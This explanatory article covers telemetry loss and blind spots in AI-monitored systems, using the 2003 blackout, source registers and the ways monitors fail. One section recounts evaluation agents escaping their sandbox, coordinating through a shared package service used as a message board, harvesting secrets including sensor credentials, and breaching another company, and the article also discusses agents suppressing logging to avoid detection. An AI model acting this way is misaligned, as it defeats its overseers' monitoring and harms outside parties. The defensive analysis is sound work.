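# Loss of telemetry in AI-monitored systems: finding blind spots and switching to fallback monitoring

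## What telemetry loss is and how it leaves operators blind

Telemetry is the data a system sends about its state and actions: log entries, performance metrics, sensor readings and, if the system is an AI agent, transcripts of what it did. Nobody can read all of it, so many operators now have an AI model read it and raise an alarm when something looks wrong. An AI-monitored system may be a factory, a company's network or an AI agent.

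Telemetry loss occurs when data that should reach the monitor is missing, partial, too late to use or no longer true. It creates a blind spot, meaning activity that the monitor cannot observe. Operators suffer a loss of view when they can no longer tell what a process is doing, even if the process keeps running normally.

### The path from machine to operator

Telemetry passes through seven stages between an event and the person who might act on it. A break at any stage can leave the operator uninformed, but breaks at different stages look different to the operator.

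| Stage | What happens there | What the operator meets when it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Generation | A machine, sensor or agent writes a record of its state or action | Nothing looks missing, because the display never had a place for the record |
| Collection | A local program picks up the records and passes them on | One machine drops out, or its last values stay on the screen |
| Transport | A network carries the records to a central point | Many machines go quiet together, or hours of old records arrive in a burst |
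| Parsing | Software turns raw text and numbers into named fields | The volume of data looks normal, but rules and searches match nothing |
| Storage | A database or buffer holds the records | The live view works and the history has holes, or new records overflow and vanish |
| AI monitor | A model reads the records and raises alarms | Readings keep changing and the alarm list stays empty |
| Human operator | A person reads the alarm and decides what to do | The alarm is there, among hundreds of others or one look-up away from making sense |

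Electricity grids have used a version of this path for decades, with conventional software doing the monitoring instead of AI. The *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force, 2004) describes the parts. Field units at power plants and substations read the position of a switch or the voltage on a line. Telephone lines or microwave links carry the readings to a master station, which polls the field units at intervals ranging from a few seconds to several minutes. Control-room software then checks the readings and raises alarms.

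A failure late in the path can be harder to spot than a cut cable. When a link goes down, a whole group of readings freezes or disappears and somebody is likely to ask why, but if the parser or the monitor fails, the other screens keep updating. On the day of the 2003 blackout, the regional grid coordinator, the Midwest ISO (MISO), received signals that circuit breakers had opened in Ohio. Its software did not yet link those breakers to the transmission line they served, so operators saw only that switches had changed position and would have had to look up the connection manually to learn that a major line was out. They missed it, and MISO discovered the loss only that evening, when staff went through the breaker log.

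### Forms and causes of loss

Telemetry loss takes five forms. In the simplest, a source (one stream of telemetry from one machine, sensor, service or agent) stops, and nothing arrives. In a partial loss, the source keeps running but some records, fields or hours are missing, and the totals may still look healthy. Late telemetry arrives complete but too late for anyone to use, and the delay shows only when someone compares event time (when the thing happened) with arrival time (when its record reached the monitor). Stale or altered telemetry arrives on time but is false, because the system keeps repeating an old value or someone changed the record. The fifth form is data that nobody ever collected. An engineer looking for missing records will not find this gap, because there was never a normal flow to compare with.

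Telemetry can be lost through accident, cost-cutting or attack. Accidental losses happen when software hangs, a disk fills up or a renamed field breaks a parser. Telemetry also costs money to move, store and, with an AI monitor, read, so an organisation may keep only one record in a hundred, delete records sooner or leave low-priority machines unconnected. Each of these decisions may be sensible, but each creates a blind spot that someone approved. An outside attacker has reason to cut or falsify the data that would expose the intrusion.

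The remaining cause of telemetry loss is the monitored system itself. An AI agent with permission to change services on the machine where it works could stop a logging service to free memory for its task or to escape notice. Operators lose the same records in both cases, but only the second is detection suppression, which means deliberately causing telemetry loss or disabling a monitor to avoid being noticed.

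Operators can seldom tell from a telemetry gap what caused it. After the 2003 blackout, some people suspected a computer worm then in circulation, as The Register (2004) recalled, and the American and Canadian authorities assigned a computer security team to the investigation. The alarm software had in fact failed silently by itself, and neither viruses nor terrorists were involved. The final report came out nearly eight months after the blackout, but an operator has only minutes to act during a gap.

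### MITRE's terms for suppression and loss of view

For losses that an attacker causes, defenders have a shared vocabulary in ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods that the American non-profit MITRE maintains. The most important entry for computer networks is T1685, *Disable or Modify Tools* (2026). It covers interference with security tools, including sensors and logging agents, and with the data they produce, whether by blocking or manipulating telemetry or by disrupting the channels that forward and combine logs. That is nearly everything on the path above between the machine and the operator. The definition usefully includes degrading a tool as well as disabling it, because a half-working sensor still counts as present on an inventory.

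Older documents will not mention this entry, because MITRE created it on 14 April 2026 and released it two weeks later in version 19 of ATT&CK. Its predecessor, "Impair Defenses" (T1562), dated from February 2020 and was listed under Defense Evasion. Version 19 split that heading into Stealth and Defense Impairment, according to MITRE's April *Updates* (2026). Stealth covers hiding from defences that still work, and Defense Impairment covers breaking them.

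According to *Remap detection rules to MITRE ATT&CK v19*, a guide from the security software maker Elastic, MITRE merged T1562 and two of its sub-entries, T1562.001 and T1562.006, into T1685, and gave the other sub-entries their own new numbers within Defense Impairment. Elastic tells its users to review every rule, exception and dashboard that refers to T1562. Anyone judging a defence from a chart of covered techniques should check which version the chart follows, because a tick beside T1562 may now correspond to several entries.

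The split also separates two monitoring problems. An intruder who hides among valid logs leaves evidence in the stream, where a good enough monitor might find it. Cutting the stream removes that evidence, but a defender can look for the cut itself. MITRE's *Impair Defenses* (2020) already noted that a lack of log events may be suspicious, and the newer entry lists the abnormal absence of expected telemetry among the signs of tampering.

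Industrial control systems, which run physical equipment such as pumps and breakers, have their own part of the catalogue. Here the terms describe what has happened to the operator's view:

- Denial of view is temporary. In MITRE's *Denial of View* (2020) the typical case is a communication failure between a device and its control source, and the view comes back once the interference stops.
- Loss of view is sustained or permanent. Under MITRE's *Loss of View* (2020), someone has to go to the equipment and restart it or run it by hand.
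- Manipulation of view leaves the display working and puts false information on it.

Recent attacks show that operators can lose their view of a system in different ways. According to MITRE, intruders in the 2025 attacks on Polish energy facilities damaged field units, protective relays and operators' workstations, and the distribution operators could no longer communicate with the facilities or monitor them. In 2026 an attacker locked American water utilities out of internet-accessible controllers, leaving them unable to monitor equipment such as water towers and lift stations. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for October list that campaign among the additions to version 20. In another incident the attacker left devices running software that had no monitoring function, so the devices stopped producing the data. In a 2026 campaign against water systems, a group known as CyberAv3ngers also manipulated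 control logic and the displays that operators read.

Physical processes can continue unaffected during a loss of view, so there may be no flood or power cut to alert operators to the problem. MITRE states that no standard detection method currently exists for either denial of view or loss of view. It lists backups, standby systems in other locations, and out-of-band communication (a channel that does not share the main system's weaknesses) as mitigations.

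These entries all assume an adversary, but operators can lose their view just as completely without one. They may be unable to tell from an alarm screen that this has happened.

### Why silence looks like safety

Control rooms depend on alarms because nobody can watch every reading at once. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force distinguished two kinds. A status alarm indicates that a device such as a breaker is open when it should be closed, or has changed position since the last scan. A limit alarm indicates that a measured value, such as line voltage, has gone outside a preset range. Both appear only when something departs from normal. An operator who works from the alarm list will therefore take an empty list to mean that nothing is wrong, although the list is also empty when the alarm function has failed.

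A small calculation shows how much hangs on the difference. Let *p* be the probability of a serious event in a given hour, *d* the share of such events that a working monitor catches, and *q* the probability that the monitor is down when an event occurs. Assume no false alarms. After an hour of silence, the probability that an event has nevertheless taken place is

*p* [*q* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *d*)] / ( *p* [*q* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *d*)] + 1 − *p* )

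With invented figures of *p* = 1 in 100 and *d* = 95 per cent, a silent hour from a monitor that never fails lowers the risk from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 2,000. If the monitor is down for 5 per cent of events, the risk after a silent hour is about 1 in 1,000, twice as high. If the monitor is certainly down, the risk stays at 1 in 100 because the silence gives no information.

Uptime figures alone cannot rule out a high *q*, because *q* depends on the monitor's state during events, not its average over the year. A monitor may run for 99.9 per cent of the year and still be down for most of the events that matter, if an attacker disables it first or if the trouble that causes the event also overloads the monitor. With *q* at 90 per cent, the risk after a silent hour is about 1 in 110, and the operator has learned almost nothing from the silence.

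### The blackout of 14 August 2003

The North American blackout of 2003 is one such case, and investigators could reconstruct nearly every minute of it. FirstEnergy, the utility whose lines supplied Cleveland and Akron in Ohio, lost its alarms that afternoon and did not know it. MISO, the reliability coordinator responsible for watching the wider region and warning utilities like FirstEnergy, had lost its own main tool two hours earlier. All times here are Eastern Daylight Time and come from the Task Force's report.

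MISO relied on a state estimator, software that fits raw measurements to a mathematical model of the grid to estimate voltages and power flows. A companion program then simulates the loss of one more line or plant to show whether the grid could survive it. At about 12:15 the estimator produced a result outside the acceptable error. A line had gone out of service, and no automatic link yet fed its status to the model. An analyst switched off the timer that ran the estimator every five minutes, corrected the line's status and had good results from both programs by 13:07, but he forgot to switch the timer back on before going to lunch.

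Staff noticed at about 14:40. A second line without a link had already tripped at 14:02, and the estimator failed again. A MISO operator mistakenly told the engineer working on the fault that this line was in service, which delayed the repair by another twenty minutes. The tools were back in full automatic operation at 16:04. Apart from the analyst's manual runs, they had been out of use for three hours and 49 minutes.

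FirstEnergy's last valid alarm came in at 14:14. The company's analysis suggests that the alarm process stalled while handling an alarm event, so new inputs piled up and overflowed its buffers. Voltages in the area had already begun to sag, which gives some reason to doubt that alarm failures and grid trouble are independent. Some remote terminals in substations also went down, starting at 14:20. The server that hosted the alarm function failed at 14:41. Its programs moved to a backup server as designed, but the alarm process was still stalled when it moved, and the backup failed too at 14:54.

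With both servers down, the operators' remaining screens became slow and in places wrong. Displays that normally refreshed in one to three seconds took as long as 59 seconds. Strip charts in the control room, which traced quantities such as total load, kept scrolling, but their pens drew the last valid reading as a flat line. The investigators found no indication that any operator noticed.

FirstEnergy's computer staff knew something was wrong because each server failure had paged them automatically, but they did not tell the control room. At 15:08 they finished restarting the main server, and the start-up diagnostics showed that all the expected processes were running. The alarm process was running but still frozen, and nobody asked the operators whether alarms had come back.

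For most of this time, FirstEnergy's system kept collecting valid measurements and sending them to MISO and to the neighbouring utility, American Electric Power (AEP). If the operators had known that their alarms were dead, they could have checked the displays by hand, though slowly and with some difficulty in picking out the screens that mattered. They didn't know, so they had no reason to try. The failure was at the monitoring stage of the path, where valid data came in but no alarms reached the operators' screens.

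Phone calls from AEP contradicted what FirstEnergy's operators saw on their screens. At 14:27 Star-South Canton, a 345-kilovolt line between the two utilities, tripped and reconnected itself, and at 14:32 AEP called FirstEnergy to ask about it. FirstEnergy had seen nothing. Its staff discussed the call with some concern at 14:51, but let it drop because they had no evidence in their own control room. AEP called again at 15:19 with confirmation from the site. The FirstEnergy operator replied that they had received no trouble or alarms and so saw no problem. A minute later, because of FirstEnergy's lack of alarms, AEP decided to treat its own correct reading as a "fluke".

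Meanwhile, FirstEnergy was losing major lines to overgrown trees. Harding-Chamberlin tripped at 15:05, Hanna-Juniper at 15:32 and Star-South Canton, this time for good, at 15:41. From about 15:35, the operators received calls in quick succession. A plant operator was worried about voltage spikes, a FirstEnergy control centre in Pennsylvania asked what had happened, MISO warned of an overload, and the Perry nuclear plant called several times. The operators started to suspect trouble but thought it was on somebody else's system. At 15:42, 88 minutes after the last alarm, one of them told the computer staff, "Nothing seems to be updating on the computers." An operator's log has an entry on the loss of alarms at 14:14, but investigators could not determine whether he wrote it then or added it later, and they found no sign that he mentioned it to anyone.

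By about 15:46, when the utilities and MISO had begun to grasp the danger, the only remedy left was to cut at least 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron. Even that might have come too late, and nobody did it. At 16:06 the Sammis-Star line failed and the cascade began. The blackout affected an area with about 50 million people and 61,800 megawatts of demand in eight American states and Ontario. Parts of the United States had no power for four days, at an estimated national cost of 4 to 10 billion dollars.

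Untrimmed trees brought the lines down, a problem that working alarms would not have fixed. FirstEnergy also did not routinely simulate the loss of a further line, so its operators might have misjudged the first failure even if they had seen it. But under the rules, the operators had 30 minutes after Harding-Chamberlin tripped to return the grid to a secure state, and they spent that time unaware that the line was gone. The Task Force's modelling indicates that cutting demand in the area before 15:41 would have kept Sammis-Star in service. Working alarms would have given the operators a chance to make that decision, but the evidence does not show that they would have made it.

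*August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), by the North American Electric Reliability Council (NERC), the industry's standards body, attributes the blackout to the decisions and omissions of people and organisations, not to software. It gives "the alarm processor failed" as an example of an inadequate explanation. The Task Force's findings support this view. FirstEnergy's alarm processing had failed before, though never in quite this way. Its alarm system also did not notify operators when it failed, though such systems can be set up to do so. A reliability rule for grid operators now addresses this gap.

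## Listing what the monitor should see and finding what it does not

FirstEnergy's operators could not tell an empty alarm list from a broken one because nothing in front of them showed what should have been arriving. A source register has one entry for every source that should be sending data, and a defender compares it with what reaches the monitor.

### The source register

These entries belong to an invented company whose AI agents write and run software.

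| Source | Owner | Normal rate (records an hour) | Greatest tolerable delay | Alarms that depend on it | Who can switch it off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent transcripts | AI platform team | 500 to 2,000 on weekdays | 2 minutes | 2 | AI platform team |
| Identity log (logins, keys, changes of rights) | Security team | 3,000 to 9,000 | 5 minutes | 4 | Cloud administrators |
| Network gateway log | Network team | 20,000 to 60,000 | 5 minutes | 2 | Network team |
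| Host sensor (programs starting and stopping) | Security team | 100 to 400 per machine | 1 minute | 1 | Security team, and any agent with administrator rights on its machine |

The owner has to explain any gap. The entry should also name the people who rely on the source, so the owner knows whom to warn.

A normal rate works better as a range for each hour and weekday than as a single average. Judged against a single average, a job that sends all its records at two in the morning appears to have failed for the rest of the day, and a weekly average can hide the loss of one-third of the records on a busy afternoon. Some sources, such as a log of new administrator accounts, may send nothing for days even when they are working, so they have no useful rate and need a separate sign that they still work.

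The greatest tolerable delay follows from how fast things can go wrong. If serious harm can follow an event after time *H*, the monitor needs time *M* to read the record and people need time *R* to respond, then the record must arrive within

*H* − *M* − *R*

If harm takes 30 minutes to occur, reading a record takes 2 minutes and responding takes 20, the record can arrive at most 8 minutes late. If the allowable delay is negative, no telemetry is fast enough, and the organisation must either respond faster or stop the agent from taking the action.

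The last column should name every person and program that could stop the source, including those that have no legitimate reason to. Anyone who has an administrator's password counts as an administrator. If the watched agent appears in the column, as it does for the host sensor above, it can disable part of its own monitoring.

### Starting from an independent inventory

A register built from stored logs will omit any machine that has never reported. An engineer in a hurry will build it this way because the logs already show which machines send data and how often. Every source on the register will then appear healthy, and the engineer will not notice the missing machine.

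The search for blind spots therefore has to start from an inventory that does not depend on telemetry. Organisations already keep several such inventories for other purposes: the cloud provider's bill, the table of network addresses, the list of user accounts and the scheduler that starts computing jobs. For AI systems, the inventory should cover workloads as well as machines, because the same model may write code for staff in the morning and be run through a security test at night, on the same hardware but with a different monitor or none.

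A comparison of the inventory, the register and the stream of arriving records can turn up four kinds of mismatch:

- An asset or workload in the inventory has no entry in the register. This is a blind spot, unless somebody decided that it needs no monitoring and wrote down why.
- A source in the register has no counterpart in the inventory. Somebody may have retired the machine, or the inventory may be wrong.
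- A registered source sends nothing. This is telemetry loss.
- Records arrive from a source that nobody registered. No alarm is likely to depend on it, and nobody will notice if it stops.

A comparison like this would have exposed MISO's unlinked lines before the 2003 blackout.

Inventories also miss machines, and comparing two inventories gives a rough estimate of how many. Suppose the cloud bill lists 400 machines, a network scan finds 300, and 240 appear in both. If the two lists miss machines independently, the true total is about 400 × 300 / 240 = 500. The lists together contain 460, so about 40 machines appear in neither. The real number is usually higher, because machines that somebody set up informally tend to be missing from both lists.

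Practitioners struggle with this stage. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) collected their complaints for the American standards institute NIST in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4). One participant pointed to staff who use AI services through personal accounts and devices, which no company inventory will contain. Others said that it is often unclear what to monitor.

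The same document lists fragmented logging across distributed infrastructure as a barrier. The parts of an AI system run on separate machines, each with its own log, and delays between them make it impossible to record the state of every agent at the same instant. A register entry that reads "customer service agent" is therefore too coarse. The register needs a line for each component that writes its own records, and someone must be able to join those records by event time. Some components may belong to other companies. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take*, give the example of a bank whose agents check new clients, where several parties hold the records and do not share them.

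Rao and colleagues drew on 87 papers and three workshops held in 2025 with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. Their findings show that people in the field encounter these problems, but not how often. The category that includes logging and infrastructure drew a smaller share of the workshop comments and the literature than most others, so it may be neglected as well as hard.

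### Checking alarms against sources

Some alarms may be unable to fire even when the register is complete. The way to find them is to list the sources each alarm needs and ask what would happen if one disappeared, such as the identity log in the invented company.

| Alarm | Sources it needs | State without the identity log |
|---|---|---|
| An agent uses a key issued to someone else | Identity log, agent transcripts | Disabled |
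| A new administrator account appears | Identity log | Disabled |
| An agent gains rights that its task does not need | Identity log, agent transcripts | Disabled |
| An unusual amount of data leaves the company | Network gateway log, identity log | Fires, but without naming the account |
| An agent contacts an unapproved address | Network gateway log | Works |
| A logging program stops on a machine | Host sensor | Works |

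One lost source disables three alarms and weakens a fourth. All six rules remain switched on, so a chart that counts rules would still show full coverage. The company should count only the alarms whose sources are still sending data, and show operators which alarms have stopped working.

Alarms that combine sources are less reliable than they look. If an alarm needs three sources and each arrives 99 per cent of the time, independently of the others, it can work at most 97 per cent of the time. That may be acceptable because combined alarms often produce fewer false alerts, but the designer should know how much availability is lost.

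Reading the table by column shows where to spend money. The identity log should have a backup path, and as few people as possible should be able to switch it off. A source that no alarm uses could move to cheaper storage if investigators don't need it. The table only shows what is supposed to happen, so testing whether an alarm really fires requires injecting a canary event, which is a known, harmless event.

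### What to record from an AI agent

Ordinary server logs will show that an agent's program ran and used the network. They will not show what the agent was asked to do or which of its actions had permission. Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, list the events that an agent's own log should contain. Grouped for a register, they are:

- **Prompts.** These include incoming messages, both accepted and rejected, and the text that the program assembles for the model from instructions, memory and tool descriptions.
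- **Tool calls.** A tool is a program that the agent can run, for instance to edit a file or search the web. The record should cover the installation of new skills, which are add-on instructions that may bring their own tools.
- **Permission checks and the use of credentials.** Refusals matter as much as approvals, since a series of refusals may be the first sign of an agent looking for a way round a limit.
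- **Memory writes.** Text that an agent stores today can influence what it does next week, after the conversation that produced it has gone.
- **Network requests and outgoing messages.**

Messages between agents need their own entry in the register, even if the designers gave the agents no way to communicate. Agents can leave notes for each other in any storage they share, and these notes will not appear in a log of the official message channel. The register should therefore include access records for shared services.

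A source can also cover less of the agent than its name suggests. Pirch and colleagues watched agents with eBPF, a Linux facility for observing activity in the core of the operating system. Such a monitor attaches to one process, and when that process starts others, the monitor can miss what they do. Containers (isolated packages in which software runs) are harder to follow because a separate service launches them, so they do not count as the agent's child processes. The researchers had to add filters for both cases. An entry for a host sensor should state whether it follows child processes and containers, because agents routinely hand work to both.

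Pirch and colleagues also warn that agent logs may hold sensitive user data, so operators should not record everything and let everyone read it. Srikumar and Nguyen argue for a shared format for recording which model ran, which tools it invoked and which data it accessed, with rules on access and retention built in from the start. This would also make missing fields easier to spot, because every agent's records would have the same fields.

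### Records that organisations drop on purpose

Many blind spots begin as budget decisions. Dynatrace's *State of Log Management in 2026* (2026) reports that half of organisations exclude an average of 86 per cent of their logs to control costs, even after filtering and aggregating them. In January and February 2026, the research firm Coleman Parkes surveyed 450 senior leaders for the report, all at companies with annual revenue of at least 750 million dollars.

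Dynatrace sells software for collecting and analysing telemetry, and it uses the survey to argue that companies should replace older logging tools with a platform like its own. The list of key findings in its press release also overstates the result by giving the 86 per cent as an average for organisations in general. The text below the list limits the figure to the "nearly half" that discard or never collect logs (Dynatrace, 2026). The share of log volume lost also doesn't measure how much protection is lost. Most log records are repetitive, so a company could drop 86 per cent of them without losing an alarm. It could also lose several alarms by dropping 1 per cent.

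The pressure behind the practice is easier to believe. Respondents reported that log volume from AI workloads grew 93 per cent in a year and that they spent an average of nearly 2.5 million dollars on logging. According to Help Net Security's *Companies are discarding the logs they need to catch a breach*, platform or cost-control teams, which answer to spending targets, usually make the cuts. The security team may learn of the decision only when it looks for evidence. The register should therefore also record the sampling rate, the retention period and who approved them.

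Sampling does very different damage to different records. If a system keeps each record at random with probability *s*, the chance that at least one trace survives of an activity that produced *n* records is

1 − (1 − *s*)ⁿ

If a system samples one record in a hundred, it has a 95 per cent chance of keeping at least one record of an activity that produces 300. With 10 records the chance is about 10 per cent, and for a single event, such as the creation of an administrator account, it is 1 per cent. An alarm that has to match two particular records will find both only once in 10,000 times. Sampling is therefore reasonable for bulk traffic but close to useless for rare, decisive events, which also take the least storage to keep in full.

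Short retention causes a different loss. Live alarms still work, but if the company deletes its logs after one month, an investigator who learns of an intrusion two months after it happened will find no logs of it.

Srikumar and Nguyen accept that logging every step of every agent is impractical. They recommend matching the amount of monitoring to the risk of each deployment, and complain that engineering budgets currently drive the choice. They also cite Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, which cut the computing overhead of its misuse filters from 23 per cent to about 1 per cent by running a light check on all traffic and a more intensive one only on what the light check flagged. Where a company can afford the storage, this is a better way to reduce analysis than sampling, because it checks every record at least once.

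Matching monitoring to risk requires ranking the workloads beforehand, but a workload ranked near the bottom may turn out to be the dangerous one.

### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well AI models can attack software. It had switched off some of the usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The agents got out of their isolated environment, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

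OpenAI already had a monitor suited to such behaviour. In chain-of-thought monitoring, one AI model reads another's written reasoning and flags signs of deception, cheating or attempts to get round safeguards. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company had applied it to many training runs of its most advanced models and to most internal use of coding agents, but not to the evaluations in this incident. OpenAI's technical report describes the earlier effort as focused on internal coding use, not research workloads. In the register's terms, the evaluations were a workload with no entry for their most important source.

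Other telemetry did reach people. In late May an internal team noticed that an agent was using Artifactory, a shared software-package service, as a message board, and also found cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June a conventional security tool raised an alert about port sweeps (systematic probing for open connections) inside the research environment. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and saw that the agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a route into the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

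The agents' heavy use of Artifactory caused an outage late on 4 July, and a second alert followed on 5 July. Responders found an unauthorised user account and signs that someone had gained administrator control. They took the service offline, preserved its storage, revoked the agents' credentials and spent two days fixing the weaknesses they had found. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July. OpenAI writes that the leaders handling the 5 July alert did not know about the message board or grasp its importance, although its responders had identified the board eight days earlier. The agents had a new message board by 8 July.

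Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had suffered an intrusion. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

The third alert came on 19 July at 12:03 UTC, when the security tool flagged unusual identity-related calls tied to Artifactory. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, five hours and 34 minutes later. At 14:43, agents had read 956 secrets from a central store, including credentials for the sensors of the security tool that had raised the alert. OpenAI does not report that the agents used these credentials against the tool, but a register for that environment would have had to list the agents among those who might switch the sensors off. With such a slow response, faster delivery of the records would not have helped.

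On 20 July OpenAI linked its own agents to the break-in at Hugging Face, and it disclosed the link publicly the next day. Its investigators dated the first file that agents had left in Artifactory to 20 April, 90 days before the third alert. Logs kept for 30 days would not have gone back that far.

OpenAI claims that its current chain-of-thought monitor, had it been running, would have caught the early activity and paged the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. That would mean a page on 10 July or earlier. The claim is plausible, since the agents often wrote openly about what they were doing, but OpenAI made it in hindsight, after using its investigation of the incident to make the monitor better at finding these kinds of behaviour. OpenAI also gives no false-alarm rate for the monitor in normal use. Küsters's general objection in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face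 Incident* applies here, that spotting bad behaviour in one transcript is a different task from raising useful alerts across millions.

The claim also assumes that a page would have led somebody to act. The 27 June alert, two weeks before the breach, reached people who understood much of what was happening, and they let the run continue. More coverage would have given OpenAI better evidence, but staff who had already declined to stop the run once would still have made the decision. OpenAI has since set clearer rules on who must respond and who can stop a run, including an expectation that responders pause the activity if they cannot dismiss a severe alert within 30 minutes.

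Outsiders have checked only part of this history. Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from the safety group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood member, says the investigation covered 7 to 13 July, the period OpenAI had defined as the scope of the incident. All three alerts fall outside that period. The security company CrowdStrike helped OpenAI validate key findings, but the account of what staff did after each alert is OpenAI's own.

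To address the coverage gap, OpenAI is setting a common monitoring baseline for all its research environments, covering identity systems, networks and the controls that manage computing clusters. It also requires chain-of-thought monitoring for every training run and evaluation in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, uses tools. For its stronger Astra class, the requirement also covers all other tool use. A rule like this covers new workloads by default, whichever team starts them, so monitoring doesn't depend on somebody remembering to add each project to a list.

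The rule still depends on knowing everywhere such a model runs. Immediately after the incident, OpenAI paused its most advanced models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access, then reviewed the workloads one by one to decide which could safely resume.

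## What an AI monitor does when its input is incomplete

Even if the register lists every workload, some records will fail to arrive, and the AI monitor will usually return a verdict anyway. Designers typically set it up to score each transcript or time window, or to label it "normal" or "alarm". A missing record contains nothing that would trigger an alarm, so the monitor tends to report the gap as "normal".

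### How a gap becomes a reassuring answer

A detector that counts failed logins gets zero both when no logins fail and when the identity log stops, so it gives a period with missing data the best possible score.

Detectors that read measurements need a number in every position, so software in front of them fills the gaps. Some programs repeat the last reading, which produces flat lines like those on FirstEnergy's strip charts in 2003. Others insert the channel's average. More elaborate systems use a second model, an imputer, to estimate the missing values from the surviving ones. Engineers usually train the imputer to minimise its squared error on data that comes almost entirely from normal operation. The estimate that achieves this is the expected normal value:

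E[ *X* under normal operation | surviving readings ]

If a gap coincides with an anomaly, the imputer fills the gap with the most probable normal pattern and can make the recorded part of the anomaly look more normal. Park, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Just Impute, Detect*, call this imputation bias. They use the same term for the false alarms that occur when poor imputation leaves a jump in the data at the edge of the gap.

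A monitor that receives a truncated transcript judges only what remains. *BTS-AgentBench* (2026) reports that the final answer alone was enough to fully diagnose only 14 of 216 failed runs by AI agents (6.5 per cent). Diagnosing the others also required records such as tool calls or earlier phases of the run. If a size limit cuts off the start of a transcript, the monitor may receive a sensible closing message but not the step that did the damage.

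Summaries lose information less visibly. Agents that work for a long time summarise their own history to save space, and *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) cites a test in which such summaries kept on average only 17 per cent of the user's constraints. If a user tells an agent to leave the production database alone and the summary omits this, nothing in the text marks the omission, and a monitor that reads the summary has no basis for flagging the agent's edits to the database.

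### Random loss and loss caused by the event

The damage depends on which records are missing. Data is missing completely at random if the chance of losing a record has nothing to do with its content or with what was happening at the time. Let *d* be the share of harmful actions that the monitor catches when it has the transcript, and *m* the share of harmful transcripts that never arrive. The effective catch rate is then

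*d* (1 − *m*)

If a monitor catches 90 per cent of the harmful actions in the transcripts it receives, but receives only 70 per cent of transcripts, it catches 0.9 × 0.7 = 63 per cent of all harmful actions when the loss is random. If 60 per cent of the harmful transcripts are missing, it catches 0.9 × 0.4 = 36 per cent.

The table applies these rates to a hypothetical month with 10,000 transcripts, 100 of them harmful. The monitor also raises a false alarm on 1 per cent of the harmless transcripts.

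| | Nothing lost | 30 per cent lost at random | 30 per cent lost, including 60 of the harmful ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcripts received | 10,000 | 7,000 | 7,000 |
| Harmful transcripts received | 100 | 70 | 40 |
| Harmful transcripts caught | 90 | 63 | 36 |
| False alarms | 99 | 69 | 70 |
| Total alarms | 189 | 132 | 106 |
| Effective catch rate | 90 per cent | 63 per cent | 36 per cent |

In the worst case the alarm count falls by 44 per cent, and a manager who treats it as a measure of danger will think the month was safer. An audit of the stored transcripts would not reveal the mistake, because the monitor still catches 90 per cent of the harmful transcripts it receives.

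The defender also cannot calculate the effective catch rate just from knowing that 30 per cent of transcripts are missing. Only 1 per cent of transcripts are harmful, so the missing batch could contain all of the harmful ones or none, and the true rate could be anywhere from zero to 90 per cent. To narrow that range, the defender has to learn something about the missing records, for example by recovering a random sample of them from buffers.

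Whether telemetry is lost often depends on the event being monitored, even when nobody intends it. *Confidence-Guided Cross-Modal Knowledge Transfer for Multimodal Anomaly Detection in Microservice Systems* (2026) notes that in a system of many small services, logs may thin out or disappear as a fault develops, while performance metrics move sharply. A crashed service, for example, writes no logs. Size limits on agent transcripts have a similar effect, because they cut the longest ones, and an agent that keeps looking for a way around an obstacle will produce a long transcript.

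### Anomaly detectors with missing channels

Park and colleagues tested whether filling gaps in telemetry helps a detector find anomalies. They used the Server Machine Dataset, which has 38 channels of measurements per machine. They replaced blocks covering between 10 and 50 per cent of each time window with zeros, then ran the detector with and without an imputer, which estimates the missing values. On one machine, with 40 per cent of each window erased, they measured detection of anomalous moments that were missing from between a quarter and a half of the overlapping windows that covered them. The detector alone found 34 per cent of these moments. It found 74 per cent with a standard imputer and 78 per cent with the team's own imputer, which was trained to preserve the information the detector uses. False alarms rose from 2.7 per cent of normal moments to 5.6 per cent with the standard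 imputer and 3.7 per cent with the team's.

An ordinary imputer helped a good deal in these results, so imputation bias seems less universal than its name suggests. But another imputer, TIMBA, did worse than no repair, because only a third of the moments the detector flagged after TIMBA's repair were real anomalies. Engineers therefore have to test the imputer and the detector together, since a low reconstruction error does not show that anomalies survive the repair.

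The benefit also depended on how many channels survived. Park and colleagues measured it in F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of anomalies found with the share of alarms that are correct. With all 38 channels, their imputer added 0.356 to the detector's score. With six it added 0.168, and with one it added 0.041, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. On three other datasets it gave no benefit. *Latent Channel Completion for Forecasting in Sensor Networks with Failed Detectors* (2026) points out that power and link failures disable whole blocks of a sensor network at once, so a real outage is likely to remove the channels that a repair would rely on.

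The test was also easier than an outage because each overlapping window had its own gaps, so a reading missing from one window usually appeared in others. Most of the benefit remained when the team scored each moment only once, but they make no claim about moments that no window recorded.

An imputer can fill only the gaps that have been detected. *MDRC* (2026) describes a traffic-signal controller that lost half its sensors. The system rebuilt the channels that a fault detector flagged and left the dead channels it missed at zero. Rebuilding still improved traffic flow when the detector missed 40 per cent of the dead channels, though it helped more when the detector found more of them. Methods for detecting silent sources can therefore be useful without being perfect. In the experiment, the detector never flagged a working sensor, which a real one sometimes would.

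### Language models given partial records

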